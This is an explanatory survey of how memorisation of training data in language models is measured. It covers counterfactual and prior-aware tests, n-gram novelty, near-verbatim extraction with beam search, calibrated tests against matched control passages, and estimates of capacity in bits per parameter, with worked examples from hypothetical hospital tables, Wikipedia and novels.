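Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a large public collection whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. Passages with 1,000 exact copies had about 4,000 further near-copies that differed by at most 14 edits. These figures are extrapolated from a search of 5% of the collection. They cover only heavily repeated passages, of which there are more than 700,000, so they don't show how many near-copies a typical passage has.

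### Is one record the right unit of storage?

If several records contribute to the memory of one passage, it may be impossible to say which of them the model stored. The same problem arises in tables. If a hospital table has one row per visit, a patient with ten visits has ten rows with the same name, birth date and insurance number. Removing one row would barely change the model's ability to complete the insurance number, so all ten rows would have low counterfactual memorisation even though the model had stored the number.

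The remedy is to remove everything that belongs to the patient. For a group of records G, the comparison becomes

mem(G) = average score of models trained with all of G − average score of models trained with none of G

where the score can be how often a model completes the insurance number. Shilov and colleagues make a similar point about *unlearning*, which means making a trained model forget part of its data. They argue that unlearning has to act on groups of related examples, because forgetting one exact copy may leave the information in place.

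The removed group must include all copies of the record, since any left in the training data can hide the memorisation, but it must also be small enough that the model can still learn the distribution from what remains. Deleting every Clerk from the toy table would leave the new model unable to predict a Clerk's income, but that wouldn't mean the old model had memorised the Clerks' records. The five-token filter of Liu and colleagues may have had a similar problem, since it removed almost a third of the text.

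For privacy, the natural group to leave out of training is all the data about one person. For a benchmark, it is probably every copy of the test file, including reformatted ones. Neither choice requires the model to store records one at a time. A stored item can also be smaller than a record, as with the survey weights that GPT-3.5 reproduced but couldn't match to people.

### A test without retraining

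Outsiders can't retrain GPT-4, and even its developer would be unlikely to do so hundreds of times. Tiwari and colleagues propose *prior-aware memorisation*, which needs only the trained model's token probabilities and a sample of its training text. It compares the probability of a suffix s after its own prefix p with its average probability after c other prefixes q₁ to q_c, drawn at random from the training data:

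ratio = P(s | p) / [(P(s | q₁) + … + P(s | q_c)) / c]

A passage counts as memorised if P(s | p) and the ratio are both above chosen thresholds. Suppose a model gives each of two suffixes a probability of 20% after its own prefix. The first is a stock phrase with an average probability of 5% after other prefixes, so its ratio is 4. The second is an insurance number with an average of 0.001%, so its ratio is 20,000.

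To check the ratio against retraining, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and selected 50 passages that ended in names. For each passage, they trained another model without it. The logarithm of the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation.

With only 50 passages, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.83. Some of the correlation also arises because both measures take the logarithm of P(s | p) in the same model and subtract a baseline. If that shared term and the two baselines were independent and had equal variance, the correlation would still be 0.5. The experiment therefore provides only modest evidence that random prefixes can replace retraining.

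We should also expect the two measures to disagree, because a suffix can depend strongly on its prefix through a rule that the model has learned. In Adult Income, the education level written in words determines the numerical code that follows it. If a code occurs in 1% of rows, a model that has learned the rule gives it a probability near 100% after the right words and about 1% after random ones. The ratio is then about 100 even if the model hasn't stored the record. A page that repeats its title can also produce a high ratio without being stored, and the retrained models of Liu and colleagues could still complete such a page. A fairer baseline would use prefixes of the same kind, but then someone has to decide which prefixes are similar enough.

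Tiwari and colleagues applied the test to two families of open models, OPT and the first Llama. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of supposedly memorised passages failed the test, meaning they were consistent with common text. The share was highest for four-token suffixes that named a person, place or organisation. In a separate set of passages known to occur only once in the training data, about 40% were also common by this standard. Near-copies could explain this, since only exact copies were counted.

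These percentages depend on the thresholds. P(s | p) had to exceed 1% for four-token names and 0.01% for 50-token suffixes. The threshold for the ratio was its average over seven short and five long stock sentences, such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon". Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't control the rate of false positives. When they varied the threshold for several sizes of OPT, the number of short passages counted as memorised stayed stable until they had cut the threshold by more than half, and the number of long ones stayed between 4 and 29. The result is therefore not very sensitive to the exact cut-off, though the count could still be wrong if the ratio measures the wrong thing.

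Some of the published scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. The name Leon Jaworski, in a passage that introduces him as a special prosecutor, has a ratio of only 3.0. That would mean the model writes his name a third as often after a random piece of web text as after the words "special prosecutor", which seems implausible. Recomputing these scores would be worthwhile before relying on the 55% to 90% figures.

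The estimated average can also be unreliable. Tiwari and colleagues used 5,000 random prefixes and repeated the procedure five times. If a suffix is likely after only one prefix in 100,000, a sample of 5,000 has a 95% chance of containing no such prefix. The estimated average is then too low and the ratio too high, so a moderately common phrase can look memorised.

A hospital that trains a small model on its own table may be able to retrain it many times. It could train 20 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that each patient's record is in the training data of about ten. It could then compare how often the models trained with and without that record complete the patient's insurance number. Ten models with the record are too few to measure small effects, but enough to notice a number that nearly all of them complete and none of the others do.

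## How is a partial match judged in running text?

A partial match in running text is evidence of memorisation if the model gives the training passage a much higher probability than it gives to comparable passages that were not in its training data. Counting matching words is not enough, because text has no columns and the count depends on how the passages are aligned. Longer matches are also stronger evidence. In a 2026 test on Wikipedia, ordinary predictability could account for about a quarter of the exact ten-token matches but almost none of the 50-token ones.

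### What replaces the columns?

Suppose that a clinic's training text contains the first sentence below and a model generates the second:

- Mrs Hale came in on 3 March with chest pain and went home two days later.
- Mrs Hale came in on 9 March with severe chest pain and went home two days later.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Words that agree position by position | 7 of 16 |
| Longest run of shared words | 8 |
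| Three-word runs in the second sentence that are missing from the first | 6 of 15 |
| Word edits needed to turn one sentence into the other | 2 |

The sentences are mostly different by the first measure, because the extra word "severe" shifts every word after it. They are near-copies by the last measure. None of the measures accounts for how predictable the words are. The ending could appear in hundreds of notes, but the surname is hard to guess, like the survey weight in the census table.

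Researchers also choose what counts as a record, which could be a sentence, a whole document or a window of 50 tokens that starts anywhere. A search of trillions of tokens, rather than a single document, will nearly always find some short match.

### Counting new word sequences

Counting short sequences is one way around the alignment problem. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues did this in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023), using a set of tests called RAVEN. They calculated the *n-gram novelty* of a model's output, which is the share of its n-grams (here, runs of n words) that occurred neither in the training data nor earlier in the same text. For a baseline, they had each model continue passages from its test set and computed the same share for the human continuations.

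Three of the models had trained on the same 103 million words of Wikipedia. About 6% of the word pairs in the human text were new, compared with 2–3% in the models' text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 31% and 17–22%. The models produced more new sequences longer than six words than the human writers did. They mostly arranged familiar short phrases in new ways, a little like GPT-3.5's new combinations of real values from California Housing.

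However, GPT-2, which had trained on a larger collection of web pages, sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. Copied 100-word runs appeared in the training data more than ten times on average, whereas random runs of that length typically appeared once.

The result for short phrases depends on the sampling method. In the main experiment, the models sampled each word from the 40 most likely. When they sampled from the whole vocabulary, their text had more new sequences than the human text at every length, but it was also less coherent. High novelty can therefore be a sign of incoherence, and it is also a poor guide to creativity. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that expert writers judged only about 9% of the expressions with the highest n-gram novelty to be creative.

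### Larger models and spoiled baselines

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, repeated the measurement on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training collection, the Pile, has 334 billion tokens. Held-out text from the Pile was a bad baseline that made Pythia look very original, because 25% of the held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data and 2.4% matched it completely.

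They therefore used Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's cutoff date, and for runs of more than four tokens the conclusion reversed:

| Source of text | New 2-token runs | New 10-token runs | New 100-token runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 8% | 93% | 99% |
| Later human text | 5% | 98% | 100% |

Larger models reused more text from their training data. At each token, Merrill and colleagues measured the longest run ending there that also occurred in the training data. Its length averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest model, 6.2 for the largest and 4.7 for the later human text. Temperature also affected reuse, and at 0.5 only 71% of the largest model's 10-token runs were new.

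A difference in genre may explain some of the gap between Pythia and people. Many of the copied runs were software licences and standard code, which are common in the Pile but presumably rare in Reddit posts and scientific papers. One licence passage that Pythia generated occurs about 45,000 times in its training data.

The training data of chat models are secret, so *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) compared their answers with ten terabytes of web text. It measured how much of each answer belonged to a string of at least 50 characters that appears word for word online. For models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the average was between 7% and 15%. The median for human writers on similar tasks was zero, but human film reviews averaged over 7% because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap,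 122 were copies of other reviews.

A 50-character match can be a distinctive string found on only a handful of web pages or a stock phrase such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Memorisation accounts for part of the overlap, since articles about news events from before the models' cutoff dates overlapped almost twice as much as articles about later events. But Aerni and colleagues concede that the boundary between common phrases and problematic copying is fuzzy.

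Longer matches are less ambiguous and much rarer in ordinary use. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the full training data of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, at most 0.03% of the outputs were complete copies of at least 50 tokens. When the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document, the figure was 0.14–0.52%. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much as they did when given the opening of a training document, but most of that text was licences, code and templates with many copies in the data.

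### Matching with small changes

Searching for exact runs misses passages that a model reproduces with slight changes. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization*, Borec, Sadler and Schlangen (2024) noticed such passages in the output of two small fine-tuned models and called this "soft" memorisation.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give a more exact definition. A continuation is *near-verbatim* if its edit distance from the true suffix s, counted in tokens, is at most a chosen number ε. The score of a passage is the total probability of all such continuations v after its prefix:

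P_near(s | prefix) = Σ P(v | prefix), over all v within ε edits of s

With ε = 0 this is the probability of an exact match.

In one example from *The Great Gatsby*, the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model gives the exact suffix a probability of 14.3%. Two slightly different versions have probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the model writes the exact suffix or a close variant at least 35.8% of the time. At temperature 0 it writes one of the inexact versions, so an exact recall test would count this passage as a failure.

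Adding up the probabilities of every near-verbatim continuation is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with at most two replacements. Estimating the total by sampling can take around 100,000 samples per passage. The 2026 study instead used beam search, which extends several partial continuations at once and keeps only the most likely ones (here about 20) after each token. Adding up the probabilities of the near-verbatim results gives a lower bound on the total, and takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

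For OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, 2.57% of the Wikipedia passages reached a probability of 0.1% by this measure, compared with 1.42% by exact matching. Some passages that the model could never generate exactly had a near-verbatim probability above 85%.

Allowing more continuations can only raise the total, so some increase is inevitable. The totals would also rise for passages the model hasn't seen, especially templates in which one name or date can replace another. To find out how much of the increase is memorisation, one has to apply the same tolerance when scoring those unseen passages.

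### A test with matched passages

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, turn that comparison into a test with a known error rate. It uses ranks, as the swap test does, but it judges one passage at a time:

1. Choose the passages to test, called *candidates*, and draw N comparable passages that the model has not seen, called *controls*.
2. Fix the model, the sampling settings, the prompts and the score. The score can be the probability of the suffix after its prefix, either exact or near-verbatim.
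3. Score the candidate and all the controls in the same way.
4. Compute the *conformal p-value*:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

The null hypothesis is that the candidate is another unseen passage of the same kind. If so, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores, and the probability that p ≤ α is at most α.

An equivalent form of this rule uses a *calibrated threshold*, which is the Kth-highest control score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down. A candidate counts as memorised only if it scores strictly higher than the threshold.

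Suppose that the clinic has 99 notes written after the model's training, and their suffixes have these probabilities:

| Rank among the controls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the suffix | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.001 | lower |

At α = 5%, K is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest control score, 0.001. A training note with a probability of 0.002 passes because only four controls score higher, which gives p = 5/100. A note with a probability of exactly 0.001 fails because it ties with the fifth control, which gives p = 6/100. At α = 1%, the threshold is the highest control score, 0.30. No note can have a p-value below 0.01, so a stricter test needs more controls.

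Now suppose the highest-scoring control quotes an old leaflet that was in the training data. That makes it invalid as a control, and without it the highest score is only 0.02. The clinic then has 98 controls, so the strictest level it can use is 1/99, slightly over 1%.

The error rate is an average over possible sets of controls. If the threshold is the highest of 99 independent control scores, its true false-positive rate will be above 2% for about 14% of such sets. The guarantee also applies to each passage separately, so testing 1,000 unseen notes at the 5% level would wrongly flag about 50.

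### When are two passages comparable?

The test assumes that candidates and controls differ only in whether the model trained on them. They should therefore come from the same source and have the same format and length, and the training data should contain nothing close to a control. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold will be too low and the test will produce false claims of memorisation. Controls that the model has seen tend to raise the threshold and hide real memorisation.

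Searching the training data for the passage closest to a generated sample selects an unusually good match, so the controls would need an equivalent search, for example through an equally large body of unseen text.

Comparing training passages with new ones can show that a prompt is a poor test of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues told a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat Wikipedia passages included in the prompt. It repeated 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the new ones, so the comparison gave no evidence of memorisation. The result for training passages alone might have looked like recall.

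### Results on Wikipedia

The main experiment tested the base version of OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. Of these, 5,000 came from entries dated from 2021 to 2023, which were in its training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its cutoff. The model received 50 tokens and had to produce the next 10 or 50 exactly, choosing the most likely token at each step.

| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
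|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Floor as a share of the training rate | 24% | about 5% |

The floor is (m + 1)/(N + 1), where m is the number of controls that the model completed. For ten tokens, m was 91. About 24% of the apparent memorisation at this length is therefore no more than the model achieves on text it never saw, though the comparison doesn't show which completions are false positives. For 50 tokens, the model completed just one control, and that passage contained text from before the cutoff, so the true floor is probably even closer to zero.

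A suffix's probability is more informative than a single completion. When tokens were sampled from the 40 most likely, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a ten-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, because many new suffixes of that length are easy to predict. Longer suffixes are harder to reproduce but provide more evidence of memorisation, so a 50-token suffix needed a probability above only 0.0000089. After subtracting the false-positive rate, 1.06% of the training passages counted as memorised at ten tokens and 2.64% at 50.

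This also shows why a fixed cut-off is risky. The near-verbatim study's cut-off, a probability of 0.1%, is strict for exact 50-token suffixes from Wikipedia but far too lenient for ten-token ones.

Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained older text that may have been in the model's training data. At the strictest possible level, removing them raised the share of training passages that counted as memorised from 0.44% to 3.06%.

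### Results on books

To measure how much of a particular book a model has stored, Cooper and colleagues compared that book with a newer one by the same author. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data. The control for *The Hunger Games*, for example, was the 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They first removed quotations of older texts from the controls, since *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes a poem by Edgar Allan Poe. They then divided each book into overlapping windows with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and set the threshold at the highest score in the newer book.

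The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. They are small because a suffix's probability is the product of its 50 token probabilities. A suffix reaches 10⁻²¹ if the model gives each correct token a probability of about 38%, roughly its best result on any 50-token stretch of new prose in the control books.

| Book | Share of the text above its threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|
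| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, had only one window above its threshold.

These results have no known error rate. Neighbouring windows share most of their words, so a book's windows aren't independent controls, and a different control book could have given a different maximum. The figures in the second column are reassuring because they change fairly little when the requirement becomes much stricter. However, people have discussed *The Da Vinci Code* online for two decades, much longer than any new book, so a model could have learned about its characters and plot from other sources and predict its sentences better as a result. This seems unlikely to explain the passages with high probabilities, but it could matter near the threshold.

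A passage can count as memorised and still almost never appear in the output. If its probability is 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of seeing it once requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term *extractable memorisation* for passages that clear the threshold and also appear within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, such passages make up 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* if they must match word for word, or at least 18.7% if up to five token edits are allowed.

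The distinction may matter in copyright law. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, note that a near-verbatim output can infringe copyright because the law doesn't require an identical copy. They expect courts to say that the model itself contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. On that view, a match with a few changed words could count as a copy, while a passage that the model would produce with a probability of 10⁻²¹ probably would not.

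### Is reproduction reliable evidence?

Liu and colleagues found that retrained models still completed passages that had been removed from their training data. This seems to count against using reproduction as evidence of memorisation, but Cooper and colleagues reply that the removal often left near-copies behind. A model trained on a near-copy did see the content, so its completion reflects memorisation. They add that a claim of memorisation always depends on a particular procedure and baseline, so the failure of one procedure doesn't discredit a calibrated test that uses another.

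The first reply is convincing for passages such as the Sixth Amendment, but less so for the alphabet and the ten times table, which the retrained models could complete even after much stricter removal. Matched controls don't fully solve this problem. If the controls are ordinary web pages, a times table will score higher than nearly all of them, although anyone could continue it. The error rate is an average over all passages of the chosen kind, so it does not hold when someone picks out an unusually predictable one. For a times table, the controls would have to be other simple patterns. Prior-aware memorisation has the same difficulty with passages that follow a rule.

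Comparing the number of attempts answers another objection, that a model sampling at random will eventually produce any text. If a model needs ten attempts to produce a training passage and billions for every comparable new one, luck is not a plausible explanation.

Cooper and colleagues concede that a failed test is not evidence that a passage wasn't memorised, since another prompt or score might show that it was. They also concede that good controls are hard to find. Recently published text isn't always new, because new pages and books quote old ones. Sometimes no close match can exist. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so the controls would have to be other detective fiction or English prose in general, and the claim would be weaker.

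Newer controls also differ from older candidates in subject matter. A Wikipedia entry from 2022 may describe events that hundreds of other training documents mention, while an entry from 2024 may describe events the model has never encountered. The older entry would then be easier to predict even if the model had stored none of its sentences. A random split made before training avoids this problem.

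## How much of a partial match is information about one record?

The amount depends on how predictable the matching values are. Nine common values can carry less information than one identifier, so two samples with the same match score can reveal very different amounts about a record. If a model gives a record probability p, the record's *surprisal* under that model, in bits, is

surprisal = −log₂ p

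A record with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. A compression program using the model's predictions could shrink the record to almost exactly that length. The entropy of a distribution is its average surprisal.

### Two samples that each match nine of ten values

A hypothetical hospital table has 10,000 patients and ten columns. Eight columns hold ordinary details with 4,096 equally likely combinations (12 bits). One is for whether the patient smokes, with both answers equally likely (1 bit). The last holds a random identifier with 131,072 possible values (17 bits). Smoking and the identifier are unrelated to each other and to the other columns. Sample A matches one patient's record in everything except smoking, and sample B matches the same record in everything except the identifier.

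| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching values | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Surprisal of the matching values | 29 bits | 13 bits |
| Chance that a record from the true sampler matches some patient in the same nine columns | 1 in 54,000 | 70% |

The true sampler usually produces a match like B's, so B's match is not evidence of memorisation. A's match is hard to explain unless the model stored which identifier goes with which details. Even a generator that had stored every identifier but filled the columns separately would produce a match like A's only about once in 4,100 samples.

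If the matching values have a surprisal of b bits and the table has n records, the chance of such a match is at most n × 2⁻ᵇ. Searching 10,000 records therefore subtracts log₂ 10,000, or 13.3, from sample A's 29 bits, and searching 1,000 samples subtracts another 10. The remaining 5.7 bits correspond to a chance of about 2% that the true sampler would produce such a match anywhere in the 1,000 samples.

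The surprisal must be calculated for the matching values jointly. In Adult Income, for example, matching both education columns gives no more information than matching one. The survey weight serves as the identifier in that dataset.

The 29 bits measure how unlikely the match would be without memorisation, not how much the model has stored. Measuring the stored amount requires the model's own probabilities.

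### Unintended memorisation and generalisation

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, split what a model holds about its training data into two parts. *Unintended memorisation* is information about the particular dataset, and *generalisation* is information about the process that produced it. If X is the training data, M the trained model, T the true process and H the entropy, then

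total memorisation = H(X) − H(X | M)

unintended memorisation = H(X | T) − H(X | T, M)

generalisation = total memorisation − unintended memorisation

The second line describes someone who knows the true process and is then given the model. In the toy table, this person already knows that most Clerks have Low income, so that pattern in the model counts as generalisation. But they do learn from the model that the Number 4817 occurs, so that counts as unintended memorisation.

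These quantities are averages over the datasets that the process could have produced. For a single record x, Morris and colleagues use the length of its shortest possible description instead. No program can compute that length in general, so they estimate it from surprisals:

m(x) = max(0, log₂ p(x) − log₂ q(x))

Here p(x) is the record's probability under the trained model, and q(x) is its probability under the true distribution. The result can't be negative because someone with access to both can use whichever gives the shorter description of the record. Record 1 of the toy table has a true probability of 0.000032, or 14.9 bits. The row copier produces it a quarter of the time, which is 2 bits, so the copier holds 14.9 − 2 = 12.9 bits about this record.

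Nobody knows q for ordinary text, so Morris and colleagues substitute a *reference model*, a larger model trained on more data. If the reference model did not train on the record, the comparison resembles counterfactual memorisation but is measured in bits.

When q is the true distribution, the chance that m(x) reaches k bits for a record the model did not train on is at most 2⁻ᵏ. This is because the ratio p(x)/q(x) averages at most 1 over such records, so it can reach 2ᵏ in at most one out of 2ᵏ of them. Ten bits of apparent memorisation would thus occur by chance at most once in 1,024 records.

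A small score can occur without memorisation. For example, a generator that always writes School, Clerk, Low and a random Number has stored no records, but it scores 1.6 bits on record 1. It scores the same on the 32% of held-out records that have those three values, so comparing training records with held-out ones would remove this effect.

### A model can store part of a value

A recall test finds a stored identifier only if the model can produce it. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured storage too partial for such a test to detect. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model, on invented personnel records, some of which contained random eight-digit identifiers. Because they had drawn the identifiers themselves, they knew the exact reference value, 26.4 bits of information per identifier.

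| Times the identifier occurs in the training set | Bits stored, on average | Chance of producing an identifier stored to this degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

The last column follows from the number of bits still missing. After one occurrence (which the adapter was trained on three times, once per pass), the correct identifier was typically over 20 times as probable as it would be under random guessing, but no realistic number of samples would reveal that. So a sample like B, with the wrong identifier, is poor evidence that the model stored nothing about the right one.

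These figures are for ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the adapter directly on the correct answers. With GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model's own successful attempts, the adapter stored nothing about any of the identifiers, because the model never produced them.

Tan and colleagues used held-out examples where no exact reference existed. They fine-tuned adapters on 2,000 additions of three-digit numbers and measured how much training shortened the code for each answer. The total reduction was 215 bits larger for the training answers than for 2,000 held-out ones. Adapters trained on different additions showed a difference of 22 bits, so about 193 bits were specific to the training examples. That averages about a tenth of a bit per example, though a few dozen well-stored answers could account for the total.

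### How many bits fit in a model?

To measure a model's total capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to generalise from. A sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. If a trained model can encode it in fewer bits, the model must have memorised the difference. As they added sequences to the training data, the total number of bits stored rose and then levelled off. *How much can language models memorize?*, the 2026 conference version, puts this limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

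Tan and colleagues obtained a similar figure of 3.95 for a model with 2.2 million parameters. Their adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on the same model. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports lower values of 1.7 for a time-series model and 1.0 for an image classifier.

The figure also depends on training. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. In their own experiments, with extensively tuned training settings and up to 40,000 passes over the data, the number of facts a model could store grew exponentially with its width, the length of the lists of numbers it computes with. However, they separately counted the table that represents each token, and this table grew with the number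 of facts. The result is a good reason to treat 3.6 as a measurement under particular conditions, but it doesn't show that a parameter can hold unlimited information.

With ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that unintended memorisation rose with dataset size until the model's capacity was full, then fell as the models began to generalise. Their explanation is that a model without room to store each text separately has to save space by using patterns that many texts share.

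Documents with rare words had the most unintended memorisation. This seems to conflict with *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, in which Arnold (2025) found that GPT-Neo models were less likely to recite structurally complex passages that occurred fewer than ten times in training. But to recite a passage, a model needs nearly all of its bits, and complex passages probably have more of them. A model could therefore store more bits about a complex passage than about a simpler one and still fail to recite it.

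### Does a model memorise first and generalise later?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that, at least for small models and artificial data, the capacity result does not mean that a model memorises first and starts to generalise only once it is full.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott trained models on an invented grammar in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026). Each sentence has five words in a fixed order of categories, plus a sixth word at the beginning or end, and each category has ten words. The grammar allows 2 × 10⁶ equally likely sentences, so a model that has learned it perfectly but memorised no particular sentence needs log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits to encode each one. An untrained model needs about 35.4.

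Early in training, the surprisal of training sentences and held-out sentences fell together towards 20.93 bits, so the models evidently began to generalise before they reached their memorisation capacity. Later, the two larger models went below 20.93 bits on the training sentences and became worse on the held-out ones, while the smallest stayed close to 20.93 bits on both.

The later stage fits the capacity account rather well. The training data contained half of the 100,000 possible five-word combinations, and specifying which half takes about 100,000 bits. By a rough count, the three models had 2,000, 30,000 and 200,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they could hold about 7,000, 100,000 and 700,000 bits. The first had far too little room for the list, the second had barely enough and the third had plenty, which matches the order in which they memorised. Capacity seems to limit how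 much a model can eventually memorise, without determining what it learns first.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) studies *grokking*, in which a model fits its training data long before it succeeds on new data. The models learned division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime p. For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 equations, and storing their answers separately would take about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter for their models, so about 55,000 parameters should be enough to store the answers.

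Spare capacity was not sufficient for grokking, since models with capacity well above the size of the data still generalised without delay. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. They timed how long each model took to learn the division rule, and how long it took to fit random answers with the same number of bits. Consistent grokking began near the model size at which memorising became as fast as generalising. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes ranked in almost the same order, though the predictions were typically about 48% too high. It is unknown whether such a race occurs in large language models.

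### Why accurate learning can require storing rare records

So far, memorisation has looked like something that a good learner could avoid. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that for some data it can't. His model is a classification task in which the data come from many subpopulations, such as species of birds seen from different angles. The distribution of their frequencies is *long-tailed*, meaning that rare subpopulations together make up a substantial share of the data. The argument has four steps:

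1. In a sample of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once.
2. Some of these singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n, which will probably come up again. Others come from subpopulations so rare that they hardly matter.
3. A single example doesn't reveal which kind it is.
4. A learner that ignores singletons will therefore make avoidable errors on the first kind, so it has to store the labels of both.

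Feldman also calculates the cost. Let τ₁ be the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once. Then

extra error ≥ τ₁ × expected number of singletons that the model labels wrongly

Suppose there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, and the frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000, and singletons make up about 17% of the sample. Getting all of them wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, to the error. With ten classes, random guesses would be right a tenth of the time, which reduces the added error to about 7 points, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%.

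The argument depends on several assumptions. The learner must have no advance information about which subpopulations are common, and must be unable to infer a singleton's label from the other examples. Storing one example must improve predictions for others from the same subpopulation. Some subpopulations must also have frequencies near 1/n. If all are either much more common or extremely rare, ignoring the singletons barely increases the error.

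There is some evidence that real data meet these conditions. Feldman describes later experiments with Chiyuan Zhang in which removing memorised images from the training set significantly lowered accuracy. For some of the removed images, the model then misclassified a visually similar image in the test set. But according to a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

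Feldman's theorem covers only labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to whole records, using the quantity that Morris and colleagues later called unintended memorisation. In one of its tasks, each subpopulation fixes some of a record's yes-or-no values and leaves the rest random. A learner with one example can't tell the fixed values from the random ones, so it has to keep nearly all of them. Each further example shows that about half of the remaining random values are not fixed. If 100 values are random, all 100 look fixed after one example, but only about six still do after five. Brown and colleagues prove that any sufficiently accurate learner must store a large amount of irrelevant detail in such tasks. Their proofs assume that the subpopulations are independent, which they call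 a significant simplification for language.

Neither argument explains why a model would store the survey weights in Adult Income. The dataset's 32,561 rows provide ample evidence that the weight is nearly unrelated to the other columns, so a model could forget individual survey weights and still do almost as well on new records.

### Where the boundary becomes uncertain

Feldman's argument gives reason to doubt that there is a sharp boundary between learning and memorisation for rare records. A model that stores the only penguin in a table of birds will also do better on the next penguin. The number of bits that count as unintended memorisation depends on the reference model. If the reference model was also trained on other text about penguins, it gives the record a high probability, so the count is close to zero. The count is high if the reference model was trained only on the other birds,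 because it then gives the record a very low probability.

The choice of reference model can also make ordinary values look memorised. If the reference hasn't learned the rule that links the two education columns, a model that has learned it will seem to have memorised the codes. But if the reference was also trained on the record, it may have stored the same identifier, and subtracting its surprisal would hide the memorisation.

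The boundary is blurred for the penguin but fairly sharp for the random identifier in sample A. This is because any reference built without the patient's record, or a copy of it, should need about 17 bits to encode the identifier.

A model's average capacity per training token also doesn't show how much it has stored about any one passage. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, that averages 0.002 bits per token, or a tenth of a bit for a 50-token passage. But a model can store a few texts almost completely and most others hardly at all, so some passages may still be at risk. By the same estimate, Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 250 billion bits. A novel of 150,000 tokens would take up less than a hundred-thousandth of that, even at ten bits per token.

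Spare capacity is equally weak evidence that a model stored something. At 20 bits each, all the survey weights in Adult Income would fit into about 180,000 parameters, but GPT-4 did not give the correct weight for any of the 250 people it was tested on.
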